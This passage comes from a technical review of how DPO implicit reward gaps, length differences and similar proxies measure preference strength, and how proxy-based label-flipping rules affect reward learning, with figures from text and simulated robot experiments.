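| Skywork | 0.7588 | 0.7189 | 0.7812 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.7327 | 0.7018 | 0.7391 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 0.7524 | 0.7392 | 0.7562 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.7052 | 0.6798 | 0.7108 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

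The lowest-gap pairs beat random ones overall every time, a solid result for so little data, but they did worse on RewardBench's reasoning questions for three of the four main datasets. The evidence that they beat the full datasets is weaker. Qi and colleagues write that their reward models beat the full-data ones in over 67.5% of cases, but their main results show this in only 11 of 20 comparisons, counting the totals.

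Qi and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the fact that DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−gap). This weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and shrinks as the gap grows, so among pairs with positive gaps, the model learns most from the near-ties. But the gap in that formula is computed with the model being trained, whereas they measured it with another model. The model being trained starts with a gap of zero on every pair.

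The selection rule also ranks pairs by their signed gaps rather than by how close they are to a tie, so a pair with a gap of −5 comes before one with a gap of 0. If more than 10% of the labels contradict the selecting model's ranking, every pair in the lowest 10% has a negative gap. Some of those pairs will be difficult, and others will be mislabeled.

Another of their results may be a sign of wrong labels. Training on the 5% of SHP pairs with the lowest gaps gave a RewardBench score of 0.6283, compared with 0.7056 for the lowest 10%. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the successful Skywork subset had fewer than 8,000. A random 5% of SHP would have been a useful comparison.

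Qi and colleagues also checked whether length explained their results. Selecting Skywork pairs by raw gap gave 0.7588 on RewardBench, while dividing each implicit reward by its response's length first gave 0.7416. They suggest that longer responses carry more training signal, which normalization discards. But selecting by length alone, using the 10% of pairs with the longest responses, gave 0.7302. This improved on the random subset's 0.7189 by only a little over a quarter as much as the raw gap did.

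Overall length therefore can't explain most of the benefit. However, a difference in length within a pair could still distort the gap, and the baseline didn't test this because it selected pairs that were long overall. Ranking the same pairs by signed length difference would test it directly.

### Large gaps as the most reliable pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also keep 10% of the data, but they choose the pairs with the largest gaps. Their reasoning is that a wrong label is less likely when the gap is large. They train a small model with DPO on a random sample, compute implicit gaps with it, and combine these with gaps from external reward models. They convert each gap to a probability p that the label is right, and for two sources the combined probability is:

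p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 from two sources combine to 0.86. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a single low gap can keep a pair out of the selection. On UltraFeedback and its variants, training on the selected 10% beat training on the full dataset by 3 to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval.

Implicit gaps correlated only weakly with the gaps from an external reward model, which was why the two were combined. Some UltraFeedback pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative gaps from the reward model. Replacing a reward model's gaps with implicit ones would therefore change which pairs count as strong, even though the two should in theory match in a perfectly trained model.

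Xu and colleagues keep every pair but give it a weight, which they multiply by the DPO loss:

weight = σ(implicit gap)^α · σ(0.01 · (length of rejected − length of chosen))^(1 − α)

With α = 0.5 and an implicit gap of 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.44 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 23.8% with this method and 15.1% with DPO, and its answers were about 9% shorter than with DPO. Using the gap factor alone also raised the win rate, but it made the answers longer than DPO's.

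DPO's own gradient weight counteracts the method's intended emphasis on strong preferences. At α = 0.5, the gap factor leaves the gradient weight of a pair with a gap of 3 near 0.05, but cuts the weight of a pair with a gap of −3 from 0.95 to 0.21. The largest weight goes to pairs with a gap of about −0.7, which the model narrowly misranks. In practice, the gap factor mostly reduces the influence of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's ranking. Qi and colleagues select these pairs first.

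### Do the studies really disagree?

| Study | Quantity | Model that supplies it | Pairs it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diwan and colleagues | Absolute difference in average log-probability | Reference model | Largest differences |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap | A separate model already trained with DPO | Lowest gaps |
| Deng and colleagues | Signed implicit gap, combined with reward gaps | A small model trained with DPO on a sample | Largest gaps |
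| Xu and colleagues | Signed implicit gap and length difference | The model in training | Large gaps, without a much longer chosen response |

Diwan and colleagues prefer pairs with a large reference difference, while Qi and colleagues prefer pairs with a small implicit gap. They could both be right, because the reference difference exists before any preference training and the implicit gap measures what that training changed. If DPO had left both probabilities in the invented pair unchanged, its reference difference would still be 1 and its implicit gap would be 0, so Diwan and colleagues would call the pair clear and Qi and colleagues would call it instructive.

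*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* makes a similar point about reward models. It treats the reward model's gap as the target and the implicit gap as what the language model has learned so far, and favors pairs with a high value of:

|reward gap| − |implicit gap|

A large reward gap with a small implicit gap suggests a strong preference that the model hasn't learned yet, so a small implicit gap alone doesn't show that the preference is weak.

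The paper uses absolute values because of pairs like the one where a reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The reward gap was 6.2 and the implicit gap was −5.5, so the language model ranked the answers correctly. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would make the mislabelled pair look extremely valuable. With absolute values, the result is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The subtraction only makes sense if the two gaps are on similar scales, and a larger β gives the implicit gap more influence.

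Qi's and Deng's teams disagree about which pairs to keep. Both rank UltraFeedback pairs by implicit gap and keep 10%, but Qi's team keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps and Deng's team keeps those with the largest. Qi's team also tested a rival method, SDPO, which they describe as favoring large margins, and their low-gap pairs beat it on all four main datasets. Deng's team also requires support from outside reward models, which may make their large gaps more trustworthy.

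Selecting pairs with large gaps probably helps more when many labels are wrong, and selecting pairs with small gaps when the labels are good and the model already handles the easy pairs. Testing this would require applying both selection rules to the same models at several levels of label noise. As with similarity, better training results don't show that a gap measures preference strength.

### Why the gap depends on the checkpoint

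At the start of a DPO run, the model is identical to its reference model, so every implicit gap is zero. Training then raises each gap in favor of the recorded label, and the loss sets no value at which the gap should stop growing. As a pair's gap grows, its gradient weight shrinks, so gaps that grow quickly at first slow down and the others can catch up.

Suppose a refusal pair and the chicken pair both have strong preferences. These invented gaps show what might happen:

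| Pair | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal against harmful instructions | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| "Above 74 °C" against "below 74 °C" | 0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Halfway through training, the chicken pair looks like a near-tie, and by the end it looks almost as strong as the refusal pair. The preferences haven't changed. The gap grew because the model took longer to learn which word mattered in the chicken pair. By the end, the model may also have memorized both labels, which is the same circularity that affects reward models.

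The weights in Xu and colleagues' method are designed to change as the model learns. A researcher who wants one strength per pair should choose a checkpoint in advance, score only pairs that the model hasn't trained on, and report β and the reference model. Comparing the rankings from an early and a late checkpoint would show how much the choice of checkpoint matters.

Changing the model may matter less. Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. When Qi and colleagues selected Skywork pairs with three different model families, the RewardBench scores were 0.7588, 0.7485 and 0.7502. The three families may still have selected different pairs, though, and neither comparison varied how long a model trained.

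The reference difference stays fixed during training because the reference model is frozen, but it depends on which reference model the researcher picks. In Diwan and colleagues' experiments, a cutoff of 2 kept 21% of UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B, 31% with Llama 3 8B and 48% with Llama 3.1 8B.

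## How can a proxy be tested before it is used?

A proxy can be tested on a dataset that records preference strengths, such as HelpSteer2-Preference or MultiPref. HH-RLHF can't be used for this because it doesn't record them. A researcher can compute the proxy from only the prompts, responses and winners, then check how well it matches the recorded strengths. If the proxy is the gap between a trained model's scores for the two responses, the model must not have been trained on the test pairs.

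The usual measure of the match is a rank correlation. She ranks the pairs by recorded strength and again by the proxy. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are n pairs without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

### A correlation that shrinks

In these ten invented pairs, the recorded strength is the average of several annotators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 3, and the proxy is a reward gap. The length difference is in words.

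| Pair | Recorded strength | Reward gap | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | +11 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | +3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | +6 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | +8 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.6 | +14 |
| F | 1.2 | 1.9 | +97 |
| G | 1.8 | 2.9 | +115 |
| H | 2.1 | 1.7 | +104 |
| I | 2.4 | 2.2 | +88 |
| J | 2.8 | 2.5 | +130 |

The squared rank differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/990 = 0.76 across all the pairs. But ρ is only 0.10 among pairs A to E, where the lengths are similar, and 0.20 among F to J, where the chosen response is much longer. The overall correlation is high mostly because the reward gap separates the second group from the first, and the second group happens to contain the stronger preferences. Length difference alone correlates with strength at 0.82, so counting words would have worked slightly better than training a reward model.

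In practice, each length band needs far more than five pairs and should be narrow enough that length hardly varies within it. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar check on MultiPref. The correlation between response time and agreement among annotators was already weak, at −0.08 within annotators, and weakened to −0.05 when they also grouped pairs by text length.

Partial correlation avoids choosing bands. It needs the correlations of strength with the proxy (0.758 here), strength with length (0.818) and the proxy with length (0.842):

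partial ρ = (0.758 − 0.818 · 0.842) / √[(1 − 0.818²)(1 − 0.842²)] = 0.22

A third option is to compare residuals. The researcher fits one straight line that predicts the reward gap from the length difference and another that predicts strength from the length difference, then subtracts each prediction from the actual value. Pair J has the second-largest reward gap in the table, but its residual is −0.15 because the line predicts a gap of 2.65 from its length difference. Its strength residual is +0.41. Across the ten pairs, the two sets of residuals have a correlation of −0.02. The methods give slightly different results, as expected with so few pairs, but in all of them the reward gap adds little information about strength beyond what length provides.

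The regression can include other features too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI responses to features of the text, holding the prompt, the model and the response's position fixed. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Someone testing a proxy for HH-RLHF should probably control for refusals as well as length.

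### When length can't be separated from quality

A smaller correlation after holding length fixed doesn't prove that the proxy was wrong. If the extra words in pairs F to J were warnings like the one about the egg allergy, they made the preference stronger, so holding length fixed removes some real strength along with the bias. The test shows how much information the proxy adds beyond length, but not whether the influence of length was justified.

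Sometimes no statistical control can separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) uses outputs written at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. The longer output was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, although human judges picked the better one in only 66.9%. There are hardly any pairs in which the shorter output is better, so bands and regressions have too little data to separate the two.

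The remedy was to reverse the lengths and have returning annotators judge the pairs again. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that this didn't fully separate bias from quality. The reason is presumably that rewriting an answer to a different length also changes its content.

The win rates in their original comparisons are also consistent with judges reacting more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is. If so, length difference may work as a proxy for which output wins but not for preference strength. But *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that the tendency to choose longer answers grew with the length difference, at least until the difference passed 100 words. Both studies measure how often people choose the longer answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

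### Separating size from direction

Accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model picks the recorded winner, can't test a measure of strength. A model could pick every winner and still give its largest gaps to near-ties. An ordinary correlation between signed values is a subtly flawed test because getting the direction right also raises the correlation.

Suppose annotators state strengths of 1, 2 or 3 equally often, with a minus sign when the second response wins, and each response wins half the time. A proxy that always has the correct sign, but whose size is 1, 2 or 3 at random, contains no information about strength. Its correlation with the annotators' numbers is still 0.86, because the average product of the two numbers is 2 · 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 14/3.

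Kaufmann and colleagues designed the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to avoid this. If u is the true utility of a response and û the predicted one, then for two responses x and x′:

PDC = correlation between |u(x) − u(x′)| and |û(x) − û(x′)|

The absolute values remove the direction. Two invented models show the effect:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Accuracy | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
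| True difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Model B | −1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 50% | 1 |

A model can always pick the better response without predicting how much better it is. It is also possible for a model to predict the exact size of every preference but get the direction of half of them wrong. That model would be a poor way to choose winners, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend PDC alongside accuracy, not in place of it.

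PDC was tested on 1,000 simulated items. The predictions were perfect at first, then the signs of some differences were reversed and the sizes of others were shuffled. Reversing signs left PDC at its maximum, and shuffling all the sizes took it to about 0. Calibration error got worse in both cases, so it couldn't show which kind of information was missing. Doubling all the utilities and adding 5 didn't affect PDC, so it can be used to compare a proxy measured in words with one measured in log-odds.

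*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* shows that, in real models, higher accuracy can come with a worse measure of preference strength. It trains models on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. A version that represented every preference equally beat the nearest baseline's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Another version, trained on strong preferences more often, was less accurate, but its implicit gaps correlated best with the differences between UltraFeedback's scores. The two versions had similar rank correlations, but the first had a much lower Pearson correlation, so it put the pairs in roughly the right order but distorted the sizes of the gaps. This distortion matters when the gaps are used as margins in a loss function, but much less when they are used to select the strongest tenth of a dataset.

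PDC doesn't remove length confounding. For the ten pairs above, the reward gap has a PDC of 0.79 overall but only 0.11 and 0.24 within the two length bands.

The test also needs true utilities, which real datasets lack. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on all of a large dataset and treating its utilities as the truth when evaluating models trained on smaller parts. This can show whether a method learns more from limited data. But a model trained on a smaller part will also score highly if it shares the reference model's bias towards length.

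### The missing correlation

The simplest result to look for is a published correlation between one of these proxies and the strengths that people stated for pairs of text responses. There doesn't seem to be one for length difference, similarity or a reward model's gap. The closest results each compare something slightly different:

| Study | What it compares | Correlation | Why it doesn't settle the question |
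|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2-Preference) | Difference between two helpfulness ratings, and stated preference | 0.90 | Both come from people, and the values are signed |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Text length, and agreement among annotators | −0.07 | It uses overall length, not the difference, and agreement isn't stated strength |
| *TrustRoboReward* | A reward model's judgements, and human ratings | 0.42 to 0.55 | The tasks are for robots |

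The figure of 0.90 is only slightly above the 0.86 that a proxy with the right signs and random sizes could reach. Still, the sizes match to some extent. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 93.4% of strong preferences came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points, and 58% of slight preferences came with a difference of 1 point.

*Llama 2* also reports that its reward scores rose with human quality ratings, which three reviewers gave each answer on a seven-point scale. This tested single answers, however, so a model could match the ratings well by scoring answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones, while failing to identify which of two answers to the same prompt is much better.

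Researchers could test a proxy against the preference strengths stated in HelpSteer2-Preference with little extra work. One complication is that those strengths are noisy. Before any filtering, agreement between annotators was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we treat that roughly as a reliability, even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about √0.489, or 0.70, with one annotator's answers, and about 0.86 with the average of three annotators. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a better result than it would be if the limit were 1.

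Wang and colleagues' filtering raised agreement to 0.878 but removed many of the weak pairs that a proxy is supposed to find. A test should include those pairs if possible.

### Shuffling the proxy

In many studies, researchers judge a proxy by whether it improves training, and shuffling is the simplest check on such results. Suppose a model improves when a researcher trains it on the tenth of pairs with the largest reward gaps. She then shuffles the gaps among all the pairs, selects the tenth with the largest gaps again, and trains the original model on those. If it improves just as much, the gaps did not cause the improvement.

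Kaufmann and colleagues' method trains a reward model on estimates of preference strength as well as on the winners. On MultiPref, it beat its main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out pairs even when those estimates were random, but the gain did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

An ordinary shuffle also destroys the proxy's connection with length, so it can't show whether a training benefit came from the proxy itself or from length. Shuffling only within length bands can help separate the two. In the ten-pair table, shuffling all the reward gaps gives an average correlation with strength of 0. Shuffling them only within the two length bands, A to E and F to J, gives an average of 0.70, close to the original 0.76. If a training benefit survives shuffling within bands but not an ordinary shuffle, it probably came from length.

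### Asking a judge and changing the seed

If no preference strengths were recorded, a researcher can sort pairs by the proxy, divide them into groups and have an independent judge pick the winners without seeing the labels. The judge's agreement with the labels should be near 50% where the proxy is near zero and rise as the proxy increases. *Secrets of RLHF* reports this pattern with GPT-4 as the judge and averaged reward gaps as the proxy. The judge should see each pair in both orders, in case it favors one position.

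However, the judge may share the annotators' biases. In *PARIKSHA*, language models picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words, and people picked it slightly more often. Agreement between a judge and human labels could therefore rise with length difference even if the longer answers were no better. Running the check within length bands reduces this problem.

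Reward gaps also vary with the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training data. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions. The median variance of a preferred response's score was 3.81 on chat prompts and 5.14 on safety prompts. Constant offsets between models could explain some of that variance, but the reward gaps also varied. They varied much less on reasoning prompts.

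Reward models can vary in this way even when their accuracy is similar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human comparisons. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the standard deviation in accuracy was less than 1 percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. A researcher should therefore compare the gaps themselves across seeds, preferably with different pretrained models. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a proxy such as word count can be the same for every seed without measuring preference strength.

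### Why agreement between proxies proves little

Checking whether two proxies agree requires no human judgements, but they can agree even if neither contains any information about preference strength. For example, if a reward gap and an edit distance each have a correlation of 0.8 with length and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64.

Two proxies can agree because they share a mistake. In one ensemble studied by Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user. A better test than agreement alone is to remove the effect of length from both proxies and see whether they still agree, though they could share other biases, such as a bias toward lists.

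Disagreement between two proxies is stronger evidence than agreement. If both had a correlation of 0.8 with true strength, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.28. If it is lower, at least one of them has a correlation with true strength below 0.8. Deng and colleagues found a weak correlation between implicit and external reward gaps on UltraFeedback, which suggests that the two can't both be good measures of strength on that dataset.

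### Will it work on another dataset?

A proxy that passes on HelpSteer2-Preference may fail on HH-RLHF, partly because the prompts differ. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the reward for extra length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length.

If one response in each pair comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, a proxy can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. That won't help in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from closely related models. Annotation instructions also differ between datasets. "Better" is the second of three degrees of preference in HelpSteer2-Preference but the second of four in the Llama 2 annotations, so a cutoff from one scale has no fixed equivalent on the other.

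The safest approach is to collect stated strengths for a sample of pairs from the target dataset, spread across the range of the proxy and of length differences, and correlate them with the proxy. With 200 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.42. That is enough to tell a useful proxy from a worthless one, but not to choose between two similar ones.

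### How much does an inaccurate gap hurt?

How accurate a proxy must be depends partly on how much the training method relies on it. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, prove results about this for a version of DPO that also receives a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap − (β/β₁) · rating gap)

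This is a margin loss like Meta's, with β₁ controlling the size of the margin. With β = 0.1, a rating gap of 2 becomes a margin of 2 if β₁ = 1/10 and a margin of 8 if β₁ = 1/40. A smaller β₁ therefore means more trust in the ratings. Their measure of a rating's accuracy is its average squared error:

Err = average of (true reward gap − rating gap)²

They compare this with Err_DPO, the corresponding error term for DPO trained on winners alone, which shrinks as the dataset grows. If β₁ = β · Err/Err_DPO, then with high probability the trained model falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

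√(C · min(Err_DPO, Err))

where C depends on how well the training responses cover what other models might write. Suppose Err_DPO is 0.5. With accurate ratings, say an Err of 0.02, the bound is a fifth of DPO's. With poor ratings and an Err of 2, the bound is the same as DPO's, because the formula reduces the weight on the ratings to a quarter. (The comparison isn't exact, since β₁ also changes the objective that the bound refers to.)

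So inaccurate gaps don't harm the guarantee, provided that the researcher knows how inaccurate they are. That condition is hard to meet, because computing Err requires the true gaps. A good correlation between the proxy and the true gaps isn't enough to estimate Err. If the true gaps are 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy gives 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but Err is 378. The researcher would have to rescale the proxy first.

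A second method from Viano and colleagues treats each rating gap as the true gap plus random noise with variance V. If rewards range from 0 to R, the bound for learning from winners alone includes a factor of e^R · R². Using the ratings reduces this factor to R² + V. With R = 5 and V = 1, the factor drops from about 3,710 to 26, so the same guarantee would need roughly 143 times fewer pairs. These are worst-case bounds, so a saving that large is unlikely in practice. The proof assumes that the noise averages out to zero for every pair. A proxy that adds 0.01 for each extra word breaks that assumption, and more data won't correct the resulting bias.

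On UltraFeedback, Viano and colleagues swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of the training pairs without changing the labels. As they swapped more pairs, performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. They reached a similar conclusion when they added random noise to the scores.

Both kinds of corruption were random, so neither resembles length confounding, where the errors all go in the same direction. Adding a small bonus to the UltraFeedback scores for each extra word in a response would be a more relevant test for anyone who plans to train on a proxy.

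## What kinds of label noise have been built from such proxies, and what did they do?

Random flips are the easiest label noise to create, but annotators probably don't make mistakes at random. They may make more mistakes on near-ties, or pick the longer response without reading either closely. To imitate such mistakes, a researcher flips labels according to a rule, trains a model on the corrupted data, and compares it with a model trained on the same number of random flips. A rule based on preference strength requires a proxy if the dataset doesn't record that strength.

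### Seven rules for flipping labels

A noise condition gives every pair a flip probability, N. The flip rate is the average of N over the dataset. In the table, t is a cutoff the researcher adjusts to reach the flip rate she wants, and a, b, q and α are constants. The last column applies each rule to the egg pair (a weak preference with a much longer winner), the chicken pair (a strong preference that depends on one word) and the refusal pair (a strong preference with a much shorter winner). It assumes the reward gaps are accurate.

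| Condition | Flip probability N | Pairs most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The flip rate itself | All three equally |
| Weak pairs | 1 if the absolute reward gap is below t, otherwise 0 | Egg |
| Similar pairs | 1 / distance², capped at 1 | Chicken |
| Strong pairs only | q if the absolute reward gap is at least 3.5, otherwise 0 | Chicken and refusal |
| Length | σ(a + b · length difference), with b above 0 | Egg |
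| Another irrelevant feature | σ(a + b · difference in the feature) | Depends on the feature |
| Mixture | 1 if α · similarity score + (1 − α) · weakness score is above t, otherwise 0 | Egg or chicken, depending on α |

The rules for weak pairs, similar pairs and mixtures come from Li and colleagues. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) restricted flips to gaps of at least 3.5, where the better option has a 97% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry. The logistic form in the two feature rows matches the flip model of FA-DPO, a 2026 variant of DPO. According to Luo and colleagues, FA-DPO estimates each pair's flip probability by logistic regression on measured features. With a = −2.2 and b = 0.01 per word, N is 10% when the two responses have the same length, 23% when the chosen one is 100 words longer and 45% when it is 200 words longer.

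Some rules can't reach every flip rate. If 40% of the pairs are strong, the strong-pair rule has to flip each of them with probability q = 0.25 to flip 10% of all labels. If only 8% are strong, it can't reach 10% even by flipping all of them. The inverse-distance rule also depends on the unit of distance, since halving every distance quadruples N until N reaches its cap. To get a chosen flip rate with that rule, a researcher has to rescale the distances or flip pairs in order, starting with the most similar.

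### Why flips near a tie can preserve the ranking

Suppose the better response wins with probability p before any flips. A label favors it after the flips if the label was right and stayed, or was wrong and changed:

noisy p = p(1 − N) + (1 − p)N = ½ + (1 − 2N)(p − ½)

Li et al. and Luo et al. both build their noise models on this equation. As long as N is below ½ for every pair, the noisy probability stays on the same side of ½ as p, so the better response still wins more often than it loses, whichever noise rule the researcher uses.

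The order of the strengths is easier to upset. This table uses the earlier gaps of 0.2 and 2.94, for which p is 55% and 95%:

| Flips | N, weak pair | N, strong pair | Noisy p, weak pair | Noisy p, strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 54% | 86% |
| Mostly weak pairs | 40% | 5% | 51% | 90.5% |
| Mostly strong pairs | 5% | 48% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Every weak pair | 100% | 0% | 45% | 95% |

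Flipping labels mostly on the near-tied pair leaves the strong pair looking stronger, but flipping them mostly on the strong pair makes it look weaker than the near-tied one, although the better response still wins both comparisons.

This theory originated in ordinary classification, with *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016). They proved that a method that learns to classify correctly from enough labels corrupted in this way also classifies clean data correctly. They proved a similar result for ranking that applies when flips become more likely closer to the boundary between the two classes, which for preference pairs is a tie.

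Detecting a weak preference can take many labels. Distinguishing a 51% preference from 50% takes roughly 25 times as many votes as distinguishing a 55% preference from 50%, because the difference is a fifth as large.

The theory also doesn't cover the rule that flips every weak pair, because N is then 1 rather than below one half. A model with enough data would learn to rank the worse response higher in each of those pairs. The mistake is small if the gaps are small, since a gap of 0.2 becomes −0.2. But the cutoff has to rise with the flip rate. If absolute gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 4, flipping the weakest 10% reverses gaps of up to 0.4, and flipping the weakest 40% reverses gaps of up to 1.6. Flipping 40% reverses four times as many pairs as flipping 10%, but lowers the log-likelihood of the data by sixteen times as much.

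All of this depends on the true gap, so a rule that uses a proxy puts its label flips near ties only if the proxy can identify ties.

### Simulated robots trained on corrupted labels

Li and colleagues compared more of these rules than anyone else covered here, but on simulated bodies learning to move, not on text. A script compares two short clips of movement and labels the one with the higher true reward as preferred, so every label is correct at first. The researchers then flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, train a reward model on the result, and train an agent to maximize that model's rewards. The main algorithm, RIME, is designed to detect random flips by finding labels that strongly contradict its reward model.

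They measured similarity in two ways, as the plain distance between two clips and as the distance between compressed versions of the clips from a neural network. For an irrelevant feature, they used the size of the torques at the joints. The weak-pair rule, which they call margin-dependent noise, flips the pairs with the smallest gaps according to the reward model in training. The table gives the agent's final return (its total reward per episode) at a 30% flip rate, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs:

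| Pairs that lose their correct labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
| Similar clips, plain distance | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |
| Similar clips, compressed distance | 663 ± 173 | 369 ± 163 | 230 ± 152 |
| Clips with different torques | 625 ± 94 | 440 ± 86 | 216 ± 70 |
| Small predicted gap | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
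| Mixture of plain distance and small predicted gap | 369 ± 169 | 295 ± 132 | 156 ± 129 |

On HalfCheetah, flipping the labels of pairs with small predicted gaps did far more damage than flipping labels at random. The 291-point difference is about 4.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real even with five runs. The 93-point difference between random and distance-based flips is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

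The kinds of flips had no consistent order of harm across the three tasks. On Walker, random flips gave the lowest return in the table, 262 points below torque-based flips. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognize torque-based flips because they follow a simple pattern. But they followed the same pattern on Quadruped, where they looked worse than random flips at 30%.

The comparison also changes with the flip rate. Across these tasks, the share of non-uniform conditions that gave lower returns than uniform noise was 83% at a 10% flip rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The dip at 20% has no obvious mechanism, and the wide spread between runs may be enough to explain it. The results table has no column for clean labels, so it doesn't show how much uniform noise itself lowered returns.

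### Why flipping apparent near-ties can be so harmful

At a 40% flip rate on HalfCheetah, the average return was 309 with random flips. It was only 2 when the flips were on pairs with small predicted gaps, which means the agent had learned essentially nothing. At first sight, this contradicts the idea that flipping labels near a tie does little harm.

One explanation is that many gaps were small only because the reward model hadn't yet learned to tell the clips apart. Early in training, many strong preferences will look like near-ties, and the rule flips those labels too, so the model learns the reverse of those preferences. Li and colleagues point out that this noise keeps adapting to the reward model throughout training. RIME is also poorly suited to catching it, because a label can't strongly contradict a model that scores both clips about the same.

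A researcher who builds a weak-pair condition for HH-RLHF would probably compute the reward gaps once, with a fully trained reward model, and keep the labels fixed afterward. That should avoid feedback between the gaps and the labels, but a small gap could still mean either a near-tie or a pair the model can't rank reliably.

The mixtures were often more harmful than either ingredient alone. At a 40% flip rate on HalfCheetah, the return was 270 with plain distance alone but 0.04 when distance was mixed equally with small predicted gaps. A mixture gave the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and flip rate. However, for the mixture of torque and predicted gap, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and picked one for each combination, apparently the most damaging. Without that mixture, the count falls from 10 to 7.

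Their torque rule has another problem. If Δ is the first clip's average torque minus the second's, the formula is:

N = σ(β · log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ))

The paper prints "sin" but describes a sign function. With β = 1, as in the experiments, N is 0.8 when Δ is 3 and 0.2 when Δ is −3. Swapping the order of the clips therefore changes the flip probability, although the paper assumes it doesn't. If the order is random, the formula flips half of all labels, however large the torque difference, so it can't by itself produce a 10% flip rate or target large differences. The experiments presumably ranked pairs by the size of the difference instead.

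### When similar clips have different consequences

Li and colleagues argue that mistakes on similar clips usually do little harm because similar clips earn similar rewards. They found some support for this when they replaced the script with language models that can read images. In CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole upright on a cart, a small Qwen model mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs, mostly ones with similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate.

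If the two images show the pole leaning at nearly the same angle, a wrong label gives the agent little information about which angles are bad. The agent can still learn to keep the pole up from the correct labels on the clearer pairs.

The larger Qwen models made fewer labeling mistakes, but those mistakes did more harm than random flips at the same error rate. At 7%, the return was −158 with the model's mistakes and −22 with random flips. At 0.8%, the returns were −46 and −23. The larger models had only one run each, so this reversal may be due to chance.

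A robot task called Hammer is a clearer counterexample. Flipping 10% of the labels at random gave a return of 4,058, but flipping the same share by plain distance gave 1,378, a difference of more than four times its standard error. A hammer that hits a nail and one that just misses it may follow almost the same path, so the plain distance between them could be small even though the difference is decisive. "Above 74 °C" and "below 74 °C" would cause the same problem in text.

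RIME didn't reliably help against these flips. Li and colleagues compared it with three algorithms that have no mechanism for detecting noise, and RIME was not the best in 94% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF often did worst. It uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, which may spread the original mistakes.

These figures can't be used to predict how the same rules would affect a chat model. The agents start with almost no skill and collect new experience under the reward they have learned, so a bad reward can stop them from learning to walk. A language model trained with DPO already writes fluently and learns from a fixed set of pairs. Distances between joint positions are also not much like differences in wording.

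### Flipping HH-RLHF labels by length

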